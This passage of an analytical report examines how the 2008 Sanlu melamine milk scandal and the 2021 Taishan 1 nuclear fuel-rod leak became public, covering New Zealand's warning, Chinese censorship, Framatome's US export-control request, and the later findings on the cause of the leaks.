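On Wednesday the news began to spread without New Zealand's help. That morning, Xinhua's first story reported only that the babies had all drunk the same brand. By 16:53, Xinhua had named Sanlu and cited the Gansu health bureau in *Milk powder being investigated after 14 babies get sick* (2008). ProMED, an international alert service for disease outbreaks, asked for information about the 14 cases the same day, according to Coulombier's *Melamine contamination of dairy products in China* (2008).

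Jian Guangzhou, a reporter at the Oriental Morning Post in Shanghai, usually gets credit for naming Sanlu first. He had read reports on local news websites of sick babies in Hubei, Hunan and Gansu, and found that Sanlu was the main brand in each place. He told The Australian (*China puts the lid on milk scandal during Olympic Game*, 2008) that he "hesitated a lot" over whether to print the name. Sanlu told him that Gansu's inspectors had tested its formula and found nothing wrong. He published anyway, and dreamed that night that the company was taking him to court. The next morning a colleague told him that Sanlu had already called several times to demand that he withdraw the story.

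Xinhua's English service had named the company on the Wednesday afternoon, and China Daily's *Firm probed over killer baby milk powder* (2008) did so early on Thursday. Jian's decision was still brave, because he had made the connection himself and had no official statement to rely on, whereas Xinhua was repeating one from a health bureau. But the brand's name was also coming out through official channels, and would probably have become public that week without him.

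### When did Beijing know?

The central authorities said they learned of the problem only in September. A Fonterra spokesman told the New York Times that the company believed the central authorities had known in August, and a Chinese blogger wrote that Sanlu claimed to have told the Health Ministry as soon as it found out, in early August. An earlier date would have helped both companies by shifting part of the blame for the delay in August to Beijing. The State Council's investigators found that Sanlu had reported the problem to the city on 2 August, but that the city had not passed the report on to higher authorities.

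Even the evidence that Chinese officials gave shows that the official account is only half true. The Health Ministry had known since July about a cluster of sick babies who had all drunk the same formula, though it may well not have known about the melamine. As China Daily summarised their findings, the investigators blamed Sanlu and the city and did not mention Gansu's report.

### How much difference the warning made

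Two events are hard to explain if the warning was decisive. The city reported to Hebei on 8 September, if the vice-governor was right, and Gansu's cases got into the press on the same day the embassy was making its calls. A diplomat's call in Beijing is unlikely to have produced a story from a hospital in Lanzhou within hours. The best evidence that the warning was decisive is how much faster officials moved afterwards. The Health Ministry had held Gansu's report for eight weeks. Two days after New Zealand's call, it named the suspected chemical, and a joint team, including police and agriculture officials, was on its way to Sanlu's home city.

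If the warning made no difference, the exposure came in the same week by coincidence. The end of the Olympics explains why exposure became possible in September, since the press could return to the subject and the city no longer had to protect the Games, but it does not explain why it happened on the 9th rather than the 1st or the 20th. The Games had closed on 24 August, and over the next two weeks the city said nothing to its superiors and official newspapers in Hebei celebrated Sanlu's science prize. The Paralympics were also still going on in Beijing when the story broke.

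The evidence best fits the view that the warning hastened an exposure that was already coming. It could have done so by giving Beijing information that the Gansu cases did not provide. Doctors in Lanzhou could identify the brand, but on 10 September Sanlu was still saying that the packaging was fake. This was believable because counterfeiters had sold worthless formula under Sanlu's name in Anhui province in 2004. New Zealand's information came from Sanlu's own board. It ruled out counterfeiting and identified the chemical, so investigators did not have to look for it. However, the city's report would have done the same and may have arrived first.

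The warning also put pressure on Beijing, even if Fonterra was right that the central authorities already knew. Until 9 September, New Zealand's ministers and diplomats had not told Beijing what they knew. The others with inside knowledge were local officials, Sanlu's own people and Fonterra, which had money at stake in China. Once New Zealand had warned Beijing, the propaganda department could not stop its government from holding a press conference. This gave the central authorities a strong reason to announce the problem before someone in Wellington did.

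Without New Zealand's warning, Sanlu's excuse would probably have collapsed within days or a few weeks. Gansu's cases were already in the news, Legal Weekly had been investigating for over a month, and Jian was working out what the provinces had in common. Even a few days mattered for families who were still feeding their babies the formula. But the exposure did not depend on New Zealand, and Beijing could have acted eight weeks earlier on Gansu's report alone.

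### Dismissals and censorship

Beijing punished officials quickly. In the week after the recall, the authorities removed Shijiazhuang's mayor, Ji Chuntang, the vice-mayor, Zhang Fawang, and three other city officials. On 22 September, as the State Council released its first findings, they also dismissed the city's Communist Party chief, Wu Xianguo, for failing to report the scandal in time and handling it incompetently, according to China Daily (2008). The South China Morning Post's *Milk scandal fells product safety chief* reported that Li Changjiang, the head of the quality regulator, resigned the same day, becoming the most senior official to lose his post. Favoured dairy companies also lost their exemption from inspection, and the regulator may have lost the power to grant it. None of the officials named in these reports came from the Health Ministry.

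State television broadcast the findings on the city's delay, which AFP (2008) described as apparently the first official confirmation that people had deliberately suppressed news of the danger. Police had arrested 18 people by then. In January 2009 a court sentenced Sanlu's chairwoman, Tian Wenhua, to life in prison, and later that year China executed two men for their part in the adulteration.

The central authorities were much less willing to let journalists look into what had gone wrong. According to bloggers quoted by Global Voices (2008), someone at CCTV said that a notice sent on the Friday, apparently the day after the recall, told staff to use only Xinhua's reports. Another blogger wrote that the propaganda department had halted critical coverage on 15 September. These accounts are second-hand, but foreign reporters also saw state media shift from criticism to stories about how much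 the public appreciated the government's response.

China Digital Times, a website that translates censored Chinese material, published what appeared to be the instructions to news websites. Editors were to use only reports from central state media and keep the story out of the headlines. Forums were not to promote it, and moderators were to delete posts that criticised the Party or encouraged people to petition the authorities. Online commentators were to steer readers towards supporting the government.

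Tianya deleted Jian's post about how he came to name Sanlu, and censors removed Fu's account of what his newspaper had known in July. In October the government stopped publishing updated figures for the number of sick children, saying the illness was not infectious. When a group of parents held a news conference in January 2009, police detained five of them. Jian left the Oriental Morning Post in 2012, after ten years there. "Now my ideal is dead," he wrote on the microblogging site Sina Weibo, according to Radio Free Asia's *Milk Scandal Reporter Quits*.

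## Why did Framatome write to the US government about Taishan?

Framatome wrote to the US government in 2021 to apply for a permit. It wanted to use American know-how on the damaged fuel at Taishan 1, and US law barred it from sharing that know-how with a Chinese plant without permission. The letter described the problem in alarming terms, several parts of the US government saw it, and CNN had it within a week. New Zealand's embassy, by contrast, had contacted Beijing in 2008 to get Chinese officials to act on the contaminated milk.

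### American know-how and a French reactor

The trade journal Nuclear Engineering International asked why Framatome would want American help with an EPR, a design the United States had no experience with, and why it would approach Washington at all when the political consequences were so predictable.

Framatome wrote to the US government in part because it is only partly a French company. EDF owns 75.5% of it, Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries 19.5% and the engineering firm Assystem 5%, according to Framatome's *Information related to Taishan's reactor number 1* (2021). It also has a large American business that makes and services nuclear fuel. An engineer in that business could know a great deal about why fuel cladding fails without having worked on an EPR. *Global Concerns And Questions Grow As China Admits Fuel Rods At Nuclear* (Tingley, 2021) cites a New York Times report that Framatome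 wanted to consult American nuclear experts. It is not public which experts or data Framatome had in mind.

Framatome also wrote because of Part 810, a set of US regulations that controls the help that people under US jurisdiction give to foreign nuclear programmes. The rules are meant to stop the spread of plutonium and enriched uranium, but they also cover ordinary power stations, because their spent fuel contains plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* lists fuel manufacture and any equipment that touches the reactor's cooling water among the controlled technologies. The rules can apply to what a foreign company does in the United States and to the subsidiaries of American companies. They cover conversations as well as shipments, so if an engineer in Virginia explains reactor technology to a Chinese citizen, that counts as an export to China.

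The Department of Energy keeps a list of countries with which companies can share most civil reactor technology without asking it for permission. The list includes France but not China. Framatome's American staff could therefore discuss a fuel problem freely with their colleagues in France, but if either group passed American technology on to Taishan, that would count as an export to China.

### The restrictions on CGN

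Permission was much harder to get because US prosecutors had indicted Taishan's majority owner, CGN, over a scheme to obtain American nuclear know-how. The Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* recounts that, according to the indictment, the scheme was meant to help CGN design and make reactor components faster and more cheaply. A US citizen charged in the case pleaded guilty in January 2017.

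In October 2018 the US government tightened its policy on nuclear exports to China. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* set a presumption of approval for sharing operational safety technology, as long as a technical analysis showed a real benefit and the recipient passed checks. It also set a presumption of denial for any transfer to CGN, its subsidiaries or related entities until CGN had dealt with the indictment to the US government's satisfaction. A request to make a CGN reactor safer fell under both presumptions. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *US government clamps down on nuclear exports to China*, thought that the presumption of denial would prevail and that exports to CGN appeared "off-limits no matter what".

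In August 2019 the Commerce Department also put CGN and three of its affiliates on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American goods or technology. The department justified the listing in the Federal Register's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) by saying that all four had engaged in or enabled efforts to acquire advanced US nuclear technology and material for military use in China.

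The 2018 policy was probably a bigger obstacle for Framatome than the Entity List, which press reports in 2021 mostly gave as the reason for its request. The policy named CGN's subsidiaries and applied directly to reactor technology. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the Entity List binds non-American companies too, but that it covers goods and technology outside the specific nuclear controls. The joint venture that runs Taishan was not one of the four listed companies. Framatome also applied to the Department of Energy, which runs Part 810, whereas the Commerce Department runs the Entity List.

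### Two routes to permission

A company could use two provisions of Part 810 to help a foreign reactor like Taishan 1 without a full licence application. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally authorized activities* sets out the conditions, and the Department of Energy's guidance adds practical detail.

| | Radiological emergency | Operational safety |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To prevent or correct an emergency, current or imminent, that poses a significant danger to people outside the plant | To help an existing civilian reactor operate safely |
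| Extra condition | The Department must judge that nothing else would deal with the emergency | The company must cite the safety standards that its help will address |
| Decision | The company may go ahead unless the Department objects within 48 hours | The company needs written approval, which the Department should decide on within 45 days |
| If officials do not answer | The help can begin | The company must keep waiting |

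The emergency route can be faster still. In urgent cases a company can telephone the Department, which can approve the transfer on the spot.

These provisions explain why Cohen's CNN story, *Concerns over possible leak at nuclear plant in southern China*, said there were only two grounds for the waiver Framatome wanted, one of them an "imminent radiological threat". Cohen did not name the other ground or the rule, but Part 810's two provisions closely fit the description, although the regulation uses the word "emergency".

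Framatome's customer was CGN, so an operational safety request would face the presumption of denial. The emergency route was attractive because it was faster and because an emergency would give officials a reason to make an exception.

### The request and the memo

Operators at Taishan 1 saw gas building up in the cooling water some time after the reactor's first refuelling in October 2020, according to *Taishan spent three days in the spotlight* (Gallier, 2021). In late May 2021, roughly seven months after the refuelling, Framatome contacted the Department of Energy about a "potential issue". Cohen reported that Framatome submitted a formal "operational safety assistance request" on 3 June, saying that the reactor was leaking fission gas. The request's name matches the slower of the two routes, whose 45 days would have run to 18 July.

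On 8 June a Framatome expert sent the Department a memo asking for a faster review. The expert called the situation "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public" and asked for permission to transfer whatever technical data and assistance might be needed to return the plant to normal operation.

The memo's most serious claims concerned the Chinese regulator, which set the limit above which Taishan's operator had to shut the reactor down. According to Framatome, the regulator first set this limit in line with French practice, then more than doubled it as more fuel rods failed. By 30 May the reactor had reached 90% of the new limit. If both figures are right, it was at more than 1.8 times the original limit, and the operator would already have had to shut it down under the original rule. Framatome also suspected that the operator was asking for another increase so that it could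 keep the reactor running.

It is less clear which limit had gone up. CNN reported that China was raising the acceptable limits for radiation outside the plant, which China's environment ministry denied on 16 June. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the ministry said that the regulator had reviewed limits on noble gases in the cooling water, and that these had "nothing to do with" radiation outside. The passages that CNN quoted suggest that the confusion came partly from Framatome's memo. In one passage, Framatome treats the shutdown limit as a separate limit that helps keep the dose outside the plant within acceptable bounds, but in another it refers to increases in the "off-site dose limits" themselves.

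Most likely, the regulator relaxed the limit on gas in the water, and CNN reported this as a change in the radiation allowed outside the plant. The ministry's denial and Framatome's central complaint would then both be accurate.

CNN also confused China's nuclear regulator with an American agency. It called the regulator the National Nuclear Security Administration and described it as a semi-autonomous agency concerned with the military application of nuclear science. That name and description belong to the American NNSA, part of the Department of Energy. China's NNSA is the National Nuclear Safety Administration, a civilian body that the French nuclear regulator calls its counterpart in *Taishan EPR* (ASN, 2021). The mistake made the dispute look more sinister, because readers could easily have concluded that a Chinese weapons agency was setting the safety limits at a power station. The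 American NNSA also handles Part 810, so it probably received Framatome's complaint about the Chinese regulator.

### How to read "imminent radiological threat"

Framatome had a strong reason to choose those words, because they nearly quoted one of the only two grounds on which it could get what it wanted. CNN's account mentions no event between 3 and 8 June that would turn an operational safety request into an emergency. The only dated measurement from the memo, the 90% figure, is from 30 May, before Framatome submitted either document. CNN printed only extracts, so the memo may have contained newer data. But on the published evidence, the company's need for a quick answer explains the change of tone better than any change in the reactor.

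The accusation against the regulator may have served the application too. The emergency route is open only if the Department judges that nothing else would deal with the problem, and shutting down the Taishan reactor was an obvious alternative. Framatome explained why a shutdown might not happen by writing that the regulator kept moving the shutdown limit. It may therefore have included the most politically damaging sentence to meet a condition in an American regulation. Framatome would have had good reason to leave that sentence out of anything it expected the Chinese government to read.

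This does not mean that Framatome invented the danger. Its figures were specific, and the US government could check them with the French authorities, as it began to do within days. Framatome also depends on Chinese customers, so making up a charge against their regulator, even in confidence, would have been a considerable risk.

In a mild statement given to CNN on Friday 11 June and posted on its website the following Monday, Framatome said that "according to the data available, the plant is operating within the safety parameters". This statement and the memo seem to conflict, but both could be literally true, because a reactor at 90% of its limit is within that limit even if the regulator has recently doubled it. The public statement left out the doubling.

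Framatome and its main owner, EDF, had commercial reasons to sound calm. EDF had been using Taishan to persuade Britain and France to build more EPRs, and to interest countries such as Poland and India, according to TIME's *Gas Build Up in Nuclear Reactor Near Hong Kong Sparks Concern* (2021). The memo was written to win a permit and the statement to reassure customers, so neither is a neutral assessment of the reactor. American officials, who had the memo and could question Framatome, took a middle view, telling CNN that the plant was not at a "crisis level" but that the leak was increasing and needed watching.

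### From a licence request to a news story

The memo spread beyond the officials who handle nuclear exports. The State Department obtained a copy. Over the next two or three days, it put urgent questions to Framatome and the French government and consulted technical experts at the Department of Energy. The National Security Council, which co-ordinates foreign and security policy for the president, met several times that week. Cohen reported two meetings of deputies and another at assistant secretary level on Friday 11 June, led by the council's senior directors for China and for arms control. US officials also contacted the Chinese government, though it is unclear how much they told it.

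By that Friday CNN was asking Framatome for comment. On Saturday the French regulator, ASN, proposed a technical dialogue with its Chinese counterpart about Taishan 1. ASN said this was because it was considering an application to commission an EPR at Flamanville in Normandy, and did not mention Framatome's memo. On Sunday evening CGN said that environmental indicators at and around the plant were normal, without mentioning a leak, as Roxburgh reported for AFP. CNN published its story on Monday 14 June.

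Several sources told CNN that the US government became involved only because of Framatome's request. The request is also why the public found out when it did. A licensing question about one reactor touched on relations with China and France, so officials in at least three parts of the government had legitimate reasons to read the memo, and any of them could have passed it on. CNN did not identify its sources, so it is unknown whether the leaker was worried about the reactor, was hostile to China or had another motive.

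The accusation against the regulator makes it possible that Framatome wanted the story to come out, or wanted Washington to put pressure on Beijing, but little else suggests either. In the extracts CNN published, the company asks only for permission to help. When CNN called, Framatome would not discuss the letter and issued its reassuring statement instead. Its own government would have been a more natural place to seek diplomatic pressure. Cheryl Rofer, a retired Los Alamos nuclear scientist, told CNN that such approaches were not extraordinary, particularly when a company thinks a country has some special ability to help.

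The US government does not seem to have been planning its own announcement. Officials told CNN that treaties on nuclear accidents would oblige the United States to speak up if there were any risk to the Chinese public, which implies they saw no such risk. If CNN had not obtained the memo, Washington would probably have kept handling the matter privately.

### Did Framatome get its permission?

No public record shows whether the Department of Energy approved the request. Under the emergency route, the memo of 8 June would have let Framatome start work within 48 hours unless the Department objected. But on 14 June CNN still described permission as something the United States could give, so either officials had objected or they were not treating the memo as an emergency notice. They would have found it hard to treat it as an emergency while telling reporters that the plant posed no severe threat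 to the public.

Framatome's statement that it was "supporting resolution" of the problem does not establish whether it received American help. The company already had a service contract at Taishan and could use French expertise there without asking Washington. If it did receive American help, it would have had to send the Department a report within 30 days of finishing the work, but that report might not have become public. The request may also have become less urgent when the operator shut the reactor down at the end of July.

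The US kept its restrictions on CGN and added a new one. On 27 September, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Suspending General License Authority to Export Radioactive Material and Deuterium* (2021) stopped American companies from sending those materials to CGN under general licences. Slides that the National Academies (2021) posted in October still listed a presumption of denial for the group.

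## Was Taishan dangerous, and what did the publicity change?

Framatome had warned Washington of an "imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public". No harm to the public followed, and the later investigations do not suggest that any was close. But the operator ran Taishan 1 for about nine months with damaged fuel, without knowing what was damaging it, and reportedly let the gas reach levels at which a French operator would have had to shut down within two days. It shut the reactor down six and a half weeks after CNN's story.

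### Running a reactor with failed rods

The noble gases move slowly from the centre of a fuel pellet to the gap between the pellets and the cladding tube, and stay there as long as the tube is sound. If the tube breaks, some of the gas escapes and dissolves in the cooling water, where a system extracts and collects it, according to *Decoding News From Taishan*, an explainer by the French nuclear society SFEN. More gas in the water can mean that more rods have failed or that existing holes have grown, so any count of failed rods in a running reactor is an estimate.

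Operators may carry on with a few failed rods because the cladding is only one of three barriers, and because stopping is expensive. Their operating rules set a maximum level of radioactivity in the water, above which they must shut down and remove the leaking fuel. Otherwise, they can wait for the next refuelling. SFEN wrote that since the 1990s no French reactor had stopped mid-cycle for exceeding the limit. World Nuclear News' *Operator to decide on Taishan 1 outage, says EDF* gives a World Nuclear Association estimate that reactors in China shut down to deal with failed fuel six to eight times a year.

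The limit mainly protects workers. According to Bloomberg's *China Nuclear Plant Issue Prompts Call for Meeting From EDF*, Karine Herviou, deputy director of IRSN, the institute that advised the French nuclear regulator, said that caps on the gas protect people doing maintenance once the reactor has stopped. She saw no risk of an explosion. Bruno Chareyron, laboratory director at CRIIRAD, a French association that has monitored radiation independently since the Chernobyl accident, was much more critical of the plant but also worried about the workers. According to The Diplomat's *Safety Concerns Mount Over Damaged Fuel Rods at China's Taishan Nuclear Plant*, he said that some contamination stays in the pipes and pumps, so maintenance staff receive more radiation.

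### Five rods or seventy

In June 2021 the Chinese regulator estimated that about five of the reactor's 63,865 fuel rods had failed, and compared this with the 0.25% that the plant's designers had allowed for. In November someone working in the French nuclear industry told CRIIRAD that about 70 had failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's industry average for 2006 was about 14 leaks per million rods, or roughly one in a core of this size.

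| | Failed rods | Share of the core |
|---|---|---|
| Industry average, 2006 | about 1 | 0.0014% |
| Chinese regulator's estimate, June 2021 | about 5 | 0.008% |
| Whistleblower's figure, November 2021 | about 70 | 0.11% |
| Design allowance | about 160 | 0.25% |

Even 70 failed rods would be less than half the design allowance, though nearly 80 times the industry average. The gap between five and 70 does not prove that the regulator lied, because it made its estimate in June while the reactor was running, and EDF said in July that the damage was still developing. The whistleblower's figure came after engineers had unloaded the core and could look at the fuel. IRSN later wrote of "numerous" failures, which is hard to reconcile with only five, but it did not give a number.

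The gas level is a better guide to how far the plant had gone beyond French practice. *中国台山原発に関するメモ* (2021), a memo by the Japanese anti-nuclear research group CNIC, summarises a Le Figaro report that French rules require a shutdown within 48 hours once the water contains more than 150 gigabecquerels (150 billion radioactive decays per second) of these gases per tonne. At the end of May, Taishan 1 was at about twice that limit.

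This agrees well with Framatome's memo to Washington, which put the reactor at 90% of its limit on 30 May. If 300 gigabecquerels was 90% of the limit, the limit was about 330, or 2.2 times the French figure. That fits Framatome's claim that the regulator had more than doubled the limit. But Le Figaro and CNN may have relied on the same source, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

EDF nevertheless called the Chinese thresholds "consistent with international practices", and SFEN also put them within the range of international averages. Limits vary between countries and types of reactor, so Taishan 1 could be within a defensible limit and still be well past the point where EDF would have had to shut it down in France.

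France has had reactors with many failed rods too. In 2002 EDF stopped its Nogent 2 reactor months early because radioactivity in the water was rising, and inspectors found 39 failed rods in 23 assemblies (bundles of rods), according to a French regulator's notice reprinted by GSIEN (2023), a group of scientists critical of nuclear power.

Counting failed rods is a poor way to judge the condition of the assemblies that hold them. Chareyron warned that if assemblies were damaged, operators might be unable to insert the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, during an earthquake. IRSN later found that the assemblies at Taishan had been swaying, and that this affected some of the accident studies that support the reactor's safety case. The swaying reduced the safety margin, which matters if something else goes wrong, but it was far from an imminent threat to the public.

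### What had stayed secret

The operator did publish some of its problems, including a small gas release from Taishan 1 on 5 April 2021, which it detailed on its website. The Hong Kong government's *Operational event at Taishan Nuclear Power Station* (2021), published on 8 April, reported that the release happened during planned work on the reactor's exhaust gas system. It was 0.00044% of the annual limit, and the event rated zero on the international scale. The announcement did not mention damaged fuel, and it is unclear whether the release was connected to it.

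The plant thus reported a trivial release but not a problem that had been growing for six months. This may be because the reporting system covers events, such as a release or an emergency stop. A slow buildup of gas that stays below the limit does not count as an event, and raising the limit makes it less likely to become one.

CGN's statement of 13 June did not mention the fuel. On 16 June the environment ministry, which includes the nuclear regulator, gave what S&P Global's *China's Taishan-1 reactor has five damaged fuel rods* (2021) called the first official explanation. This came eight months after the problem appeared and two days after the story was published.

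Even then the regulator did not say plainly that it had raised the gas limit. *Safety Guaranteed Following Minor Fuel Rod Cladding Failure, Says China* (Dalton, 2021) described the change as a revision of the technical specifications, and China Daily (2021) quoted the ministry as calling it an "adjustment". S&P Global took it to mean an increase. EDF's account supports that reading. EDF told Bloomberg that it had learned in December 2020, about five months before Framatome contacted Washington, that the operator had begun discussing the maximum gas limits.

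### What EDF knew

EDF's account of what it knew was odd. It said it first heard about the fuel rod problem in October 2020 but learned of the gas build-up only on 12 June 2021, according to AFP's *Nuclear reactor problem a new headache for designer and China* (2021). Yet its subsidiary Framatome had contacted the US Department of Energy in late May and had written formally about a leak of fission gas on 3 June.

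Anyone who heard about failed rods in October would also have known that some gas was escaping, because radioactive material in the water is the main sign of a failed rod in a running reactor. By December EDF knew that the operator was discussing the gas limits, and a company that runs dozens of reactors would have understood why.

EDF may have meant that it did not know how high the gas had risen. Framatome worked at Taishan under its own contract and may have had figures that the operator had not shared with its shareholders. But if EDF did not know, Framatome told a foreign government about an "imminent radiological threat" at a plant 30% owned by EDF, its own main owner, without telling EDF how serious the figures were. If Framatome did tell EDF, the date of 12 June is misleading. That was also the day after CNN asked Framatome for comment, which suggests that press attention brought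 the news to EDF's management or made it impossible to ignore.

Either way, EDF had known about the damaged fuel for eight months without telling the public. Paul Dorfman, a researcher at University College London, told AFP that both the Chinese regulators and the French companies seemed to "have acted in bad faith". That charge is too strong if EDF believed only a few rods were leaking. But EDF was using Taishan to sell the EPR abroad, so it had no commercial reason to volunteer the information.

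### From the board meeting to the shutdown

On 14 June, the day CNN's story appeared, EDF announced that it had requested an extraordinary board meeting. A spokesman said it was too early to talk about stopping the reactor. The board met on 22 July, more than five weeks later.

That day EDF said publicly that under its procedures in France, it would have shut the reactor down "to accurately assess the situation in progress and stop its development". An EDF executive told journalists that the situation was "not urgent", according to AFP's *France would have shut reactor after Taishan-style fault* (2021). A spokesperson, however, told CNN that it was "not an emergency" but was "a serious situation that is evolving", in a report relayed by Salisbury CND's *Chinese Reactor with Problems* (2021).

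Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *EDF says co-owned China nuclear plant problems enough to warrant shutdown* pointed out that EDF did not ask CGN to stop the reactor. But EDF clearly thought the reactor should not be running, and a minority shareholder could hardly have said more without openly accusing its partner.

Eight days later, on 30 July, CGN announced that it was taking Taishan 1 offline to find the cause and replace the damaged fuel. It said the damage was within the allowed range and the reactor "can continue to operate stably", World Nuclear News reported. CGN said it decided on the shutdown after "full communication" between Chinese and French technical staff. According to CNIC, it also said it was being cautious because Taishan 1 was the world's first EPR.

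CGN's explanation makes a purely technical cause hard to accept. If the reactor was within its limits and could keep running, no rule required a shutdown, and Taishan 1 had always been the world's first EPR. The operator also had good reason to keep it running, because Guangdong was short of electricity that summer and more than 20 of its cities were rationing power to businesses, Bloomberg reported. The difference since May was that the world knew about the damaged fuel and EDF had publicly said what it would do in France.

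The best argument on the other side is that the fuel was getting worse. IRSN wrote in a January 2023 opinion, quoted by GSIEN, that the abnormal rise in gas had forced the operator to stop. The reactor had already reached 90% of its limit by the end of May. French engineers would presumably have pressed for a shutdown in private, with a stronger case each week. But EDF still said on 22 July that the reactor was below the threshold, which is puzzling. Either the rise had slowed, or the regulator had raised the limit again, as Framatome suspected it would be asked to do.

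Publicity probably brought the shutdown forward, mainly by getting EDF to act. EDF already had a say on the board as a shareholder, but it announced its request for a special meeting only when the story broke. The time gained was limited, since CRIIRAD calculated that the reactor stopped about six months before the planned end of its fuel cycle, when the operator would have had to open it anyway. Even without publicity, the growing damage might have forced a stop before then.

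### The whistleblower

Engineers finished unloading the fuel on 22 August 2021, with help from Framatome's experts. On 27 November CRIIRAD wrote to the president of ASN, the French regulator, with information from a whistleblower in the French nuclear industry. According to CRIIRAD's *Request for clarification concerning the cladding rupture incident* (2021), the whistleblower said that the 70 leaking rods were spread over about 30 assemblies and that many of the springs holding rods in place had broken. Chareyron told The Diplomat that the whistleblower would probably be fired if they came forward.

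The whistleblower blamed the damage mainly on abnormal vibration, which they traced to the design of the reactor vessel. In an EPR, water turns 180 degrees at the bottom of the vessel before rising through the core. The whistleblower said the water rose unevenly, creating a sideways current that moved the fuel assemblies, especially those at the edge. CRIIRAD also asked ASN whether Framatome had seen signs of the problem when it tested a one-fifth scale model in 2007 and 2008.

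This disclosure was more serious for the French industry than CNN's, because a fault in the vessel would also affect the EPRs under construction in France, Finland and Britain, while a few failed rods concerned only one plant in China.

ASN's deputy head, Julien Collet, said that much work remained at the French EPR at Flamanville before it could start, and that feedback from Taishan "must take place". The Diplomat presented this as a halt to the project, which Collet's words do not support. ASN replied to CRIIRAD on 15 December, but CRIIRAD complained in a letter to EDF, *Les incidents survenus sur l'EPR Taishan 1* (2022), that the reply lacked the answers it had expected.

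By then, EDF had given its own explanation in its *Update on the Flamanville EPR*, published on 12 January 2022. The company said inspections had found mechanical wear of a kind already known from several French reactors, and that this "does not question the design of the EPR".

### Why the rods failed

The French authorities' later findings support part of each account. According to IRSN's *Retour d'expérience des projets d'EPR dans le monde* (2022), the leaks began with broken springs in the grids, the metal frames that hold the rods in place. Manufacturing leaves the springs under stress, which makes them prone to cracking in the reactor's water. Normally the neutrons in the core soon relax that stress. But in an EPR the lowest grid sits below the fuel pellets, and the assemblies at the edge of the core receive fewer neutrons, so the springs there stayed under stress and cracked. Taishan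 1's slow start-up made this worse. Once the springs broke, the rods vibrated against them until the cladding wore through.

This had happened in France in the early 2010s. Since 2019 the manufacturer had heat-treated the metal for the springs to prevent it, but the fuel in Taishan's first core was older, according to *Réacteur EPR de Flamanville* (2023), a letter from the regulator ASN to EDF. ASN attributed part of the damage to unsuitable material in the fuel assemblies. The Chinese regulator had blamed "uncontrollable factors" in manufacturing, transport and loading, but this cause was well known and the industry had a remedy.

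EDF was therefore right that the leaks had precedents in France, but ASN attributed the damage from the swaying to the vessel's design. IRSN found that the flow of water at the bottom of the vessel fluctuated, which made whole assemblies move about once a second and grind their grids against the heavy steel structure around the core. Older French reactors have plates and columns at the bottom of the vessel that help steady the water, while the EPR has a smaller space there and a single device that does not cover the whole inlet to the core. The one-fifth scale tests had not predicted the problem.

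The whistleblower was therefore right about the vessel and the swaying, but seems to have overstated how much these problems contributed to the leaks. IRSN agreed with EDF that broken springs were the cause, although it thought the flow of water had made leaks more likely. EDF's assurance about the design was at best incomplete.

In its letter to Washington, Framatome had complained about the Chinese regulator's limits, but the findings showed that the faults lay in fuel it had supplied and a reactor it had designed. Framatome could not have been sure of this in June 2021, because nobody could inspect the fuel until the reactor stopped.

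### Changes at Flamanville

EDF had already received its first load of fuel for Flamanville, made to the older specification. It replaced the 64 assemblies at the edge of the core, out of 241, and changed other parts of the plan.

| Problem at Taishan 1 | Cause | Response at Flamanville |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking rods | Cracked springs in the lower grids | Heat-treated springs in the 64 new assemblies |
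| Worn grids at the edge of the core | Swaying assemblies | A stiffer alloy in the 64 assemblies, extra welds from the second fuel cycle, and later a change to the bottom of the vessel |
| Fluctuating power readings | Swaying assemblies | New filter settings in the system that stops the reactor automatically, and tighter operating limits |
| Corroded cladding near the top of the rods | Too little iron in the alloy, and local boiling | More iron in the cladding of the 64 assemblies |

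ASN said the fuel changes were improvements but would not remove all the effects of the uneven flow. EDF planned to correct the flow itself only after the reactor's first cycles, once it had tested a solution on a scale model. The French group Global Chance objected that this would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, once the vessel was radioactive, and asked ASN to refuse permission to start the reactor.

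Most of these changes would probably have happened without any publicity, because French companies and regulators had their own channels for learning from the reactor. EDF was a shareholder at Taishan and the future operator of Flamanville, and Framatome's engineers had helped to unload the damaged fuel. In its annual report for 2020, ASN had already mentioned "anomalies on the power distributions" in the Taishan cores.

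CRIIRAD's letter mainly changed what the public knew, by raising the issue of the vessel's design 11 months before IRSN's report explained the problem in detail. The French side also stayed discreet for a long time. ASN's letter of April 2023 refers to Taishan only as "the first EPR to enter service".

### After the restart

Taishan 1 returned to the grid in August 2022, after more than a year offline. GSIEN reported that the French weekly Le Canard enchaîné had revealed in July 2023 that the reactor had been down again since 1 February. The newspaper blamed unexpectedly fast corrosion of the cladding, caused by too little iron in the alloy. In this kind of corrosion, flakes of oxide break off the cladding, which can make it more likely to fail in an accident.

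Inspectors had already seen the corrosion after the 2021 shutdown, and EDF knew of it from its own reactors. It was separate from the broken springs, so replacing the leaking rods would not have fixed it. By late 2023, IRSN was reviewing how EDF had accounted for the corrosion for Flamanville's start-up (IRSN, 2023).

The Chinese authorities still announce minor events promptly. On 30 April 2026 inspectors found two curled, chip-like pieces of foreign material in a steam generator at Taishan 1, and Hong Kong's government reported this on 4 May in *Taishan power plant event reported* (2026). In August a patrol found a small water leak at a pool door in Unit 2, according to The Standard's *Minor leak at Taishan Nuclear Power Station classified as Level 0 deviation* (2026). The operator had been just as open about the tiny gas release of April 2021, while saying nothing about the fuel. According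 to GSIEN, the corrosion in 2023 again became public only through a newspaper, five months into the outage.

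## Why do most foreign partners stay silent?

The cases of Fonterra and Framatome can be studied because what the companies knew became public. If another foreign partner learned of an accident in China and kept quiet, and nobody else exposed it, the case would still be unknown. These two incidents therefore can't show how often partners speak up. Some unknown cases may be cover-ups, while in others a partner may have persuaded a Chinese company to fix a fault before it hurt anyone.

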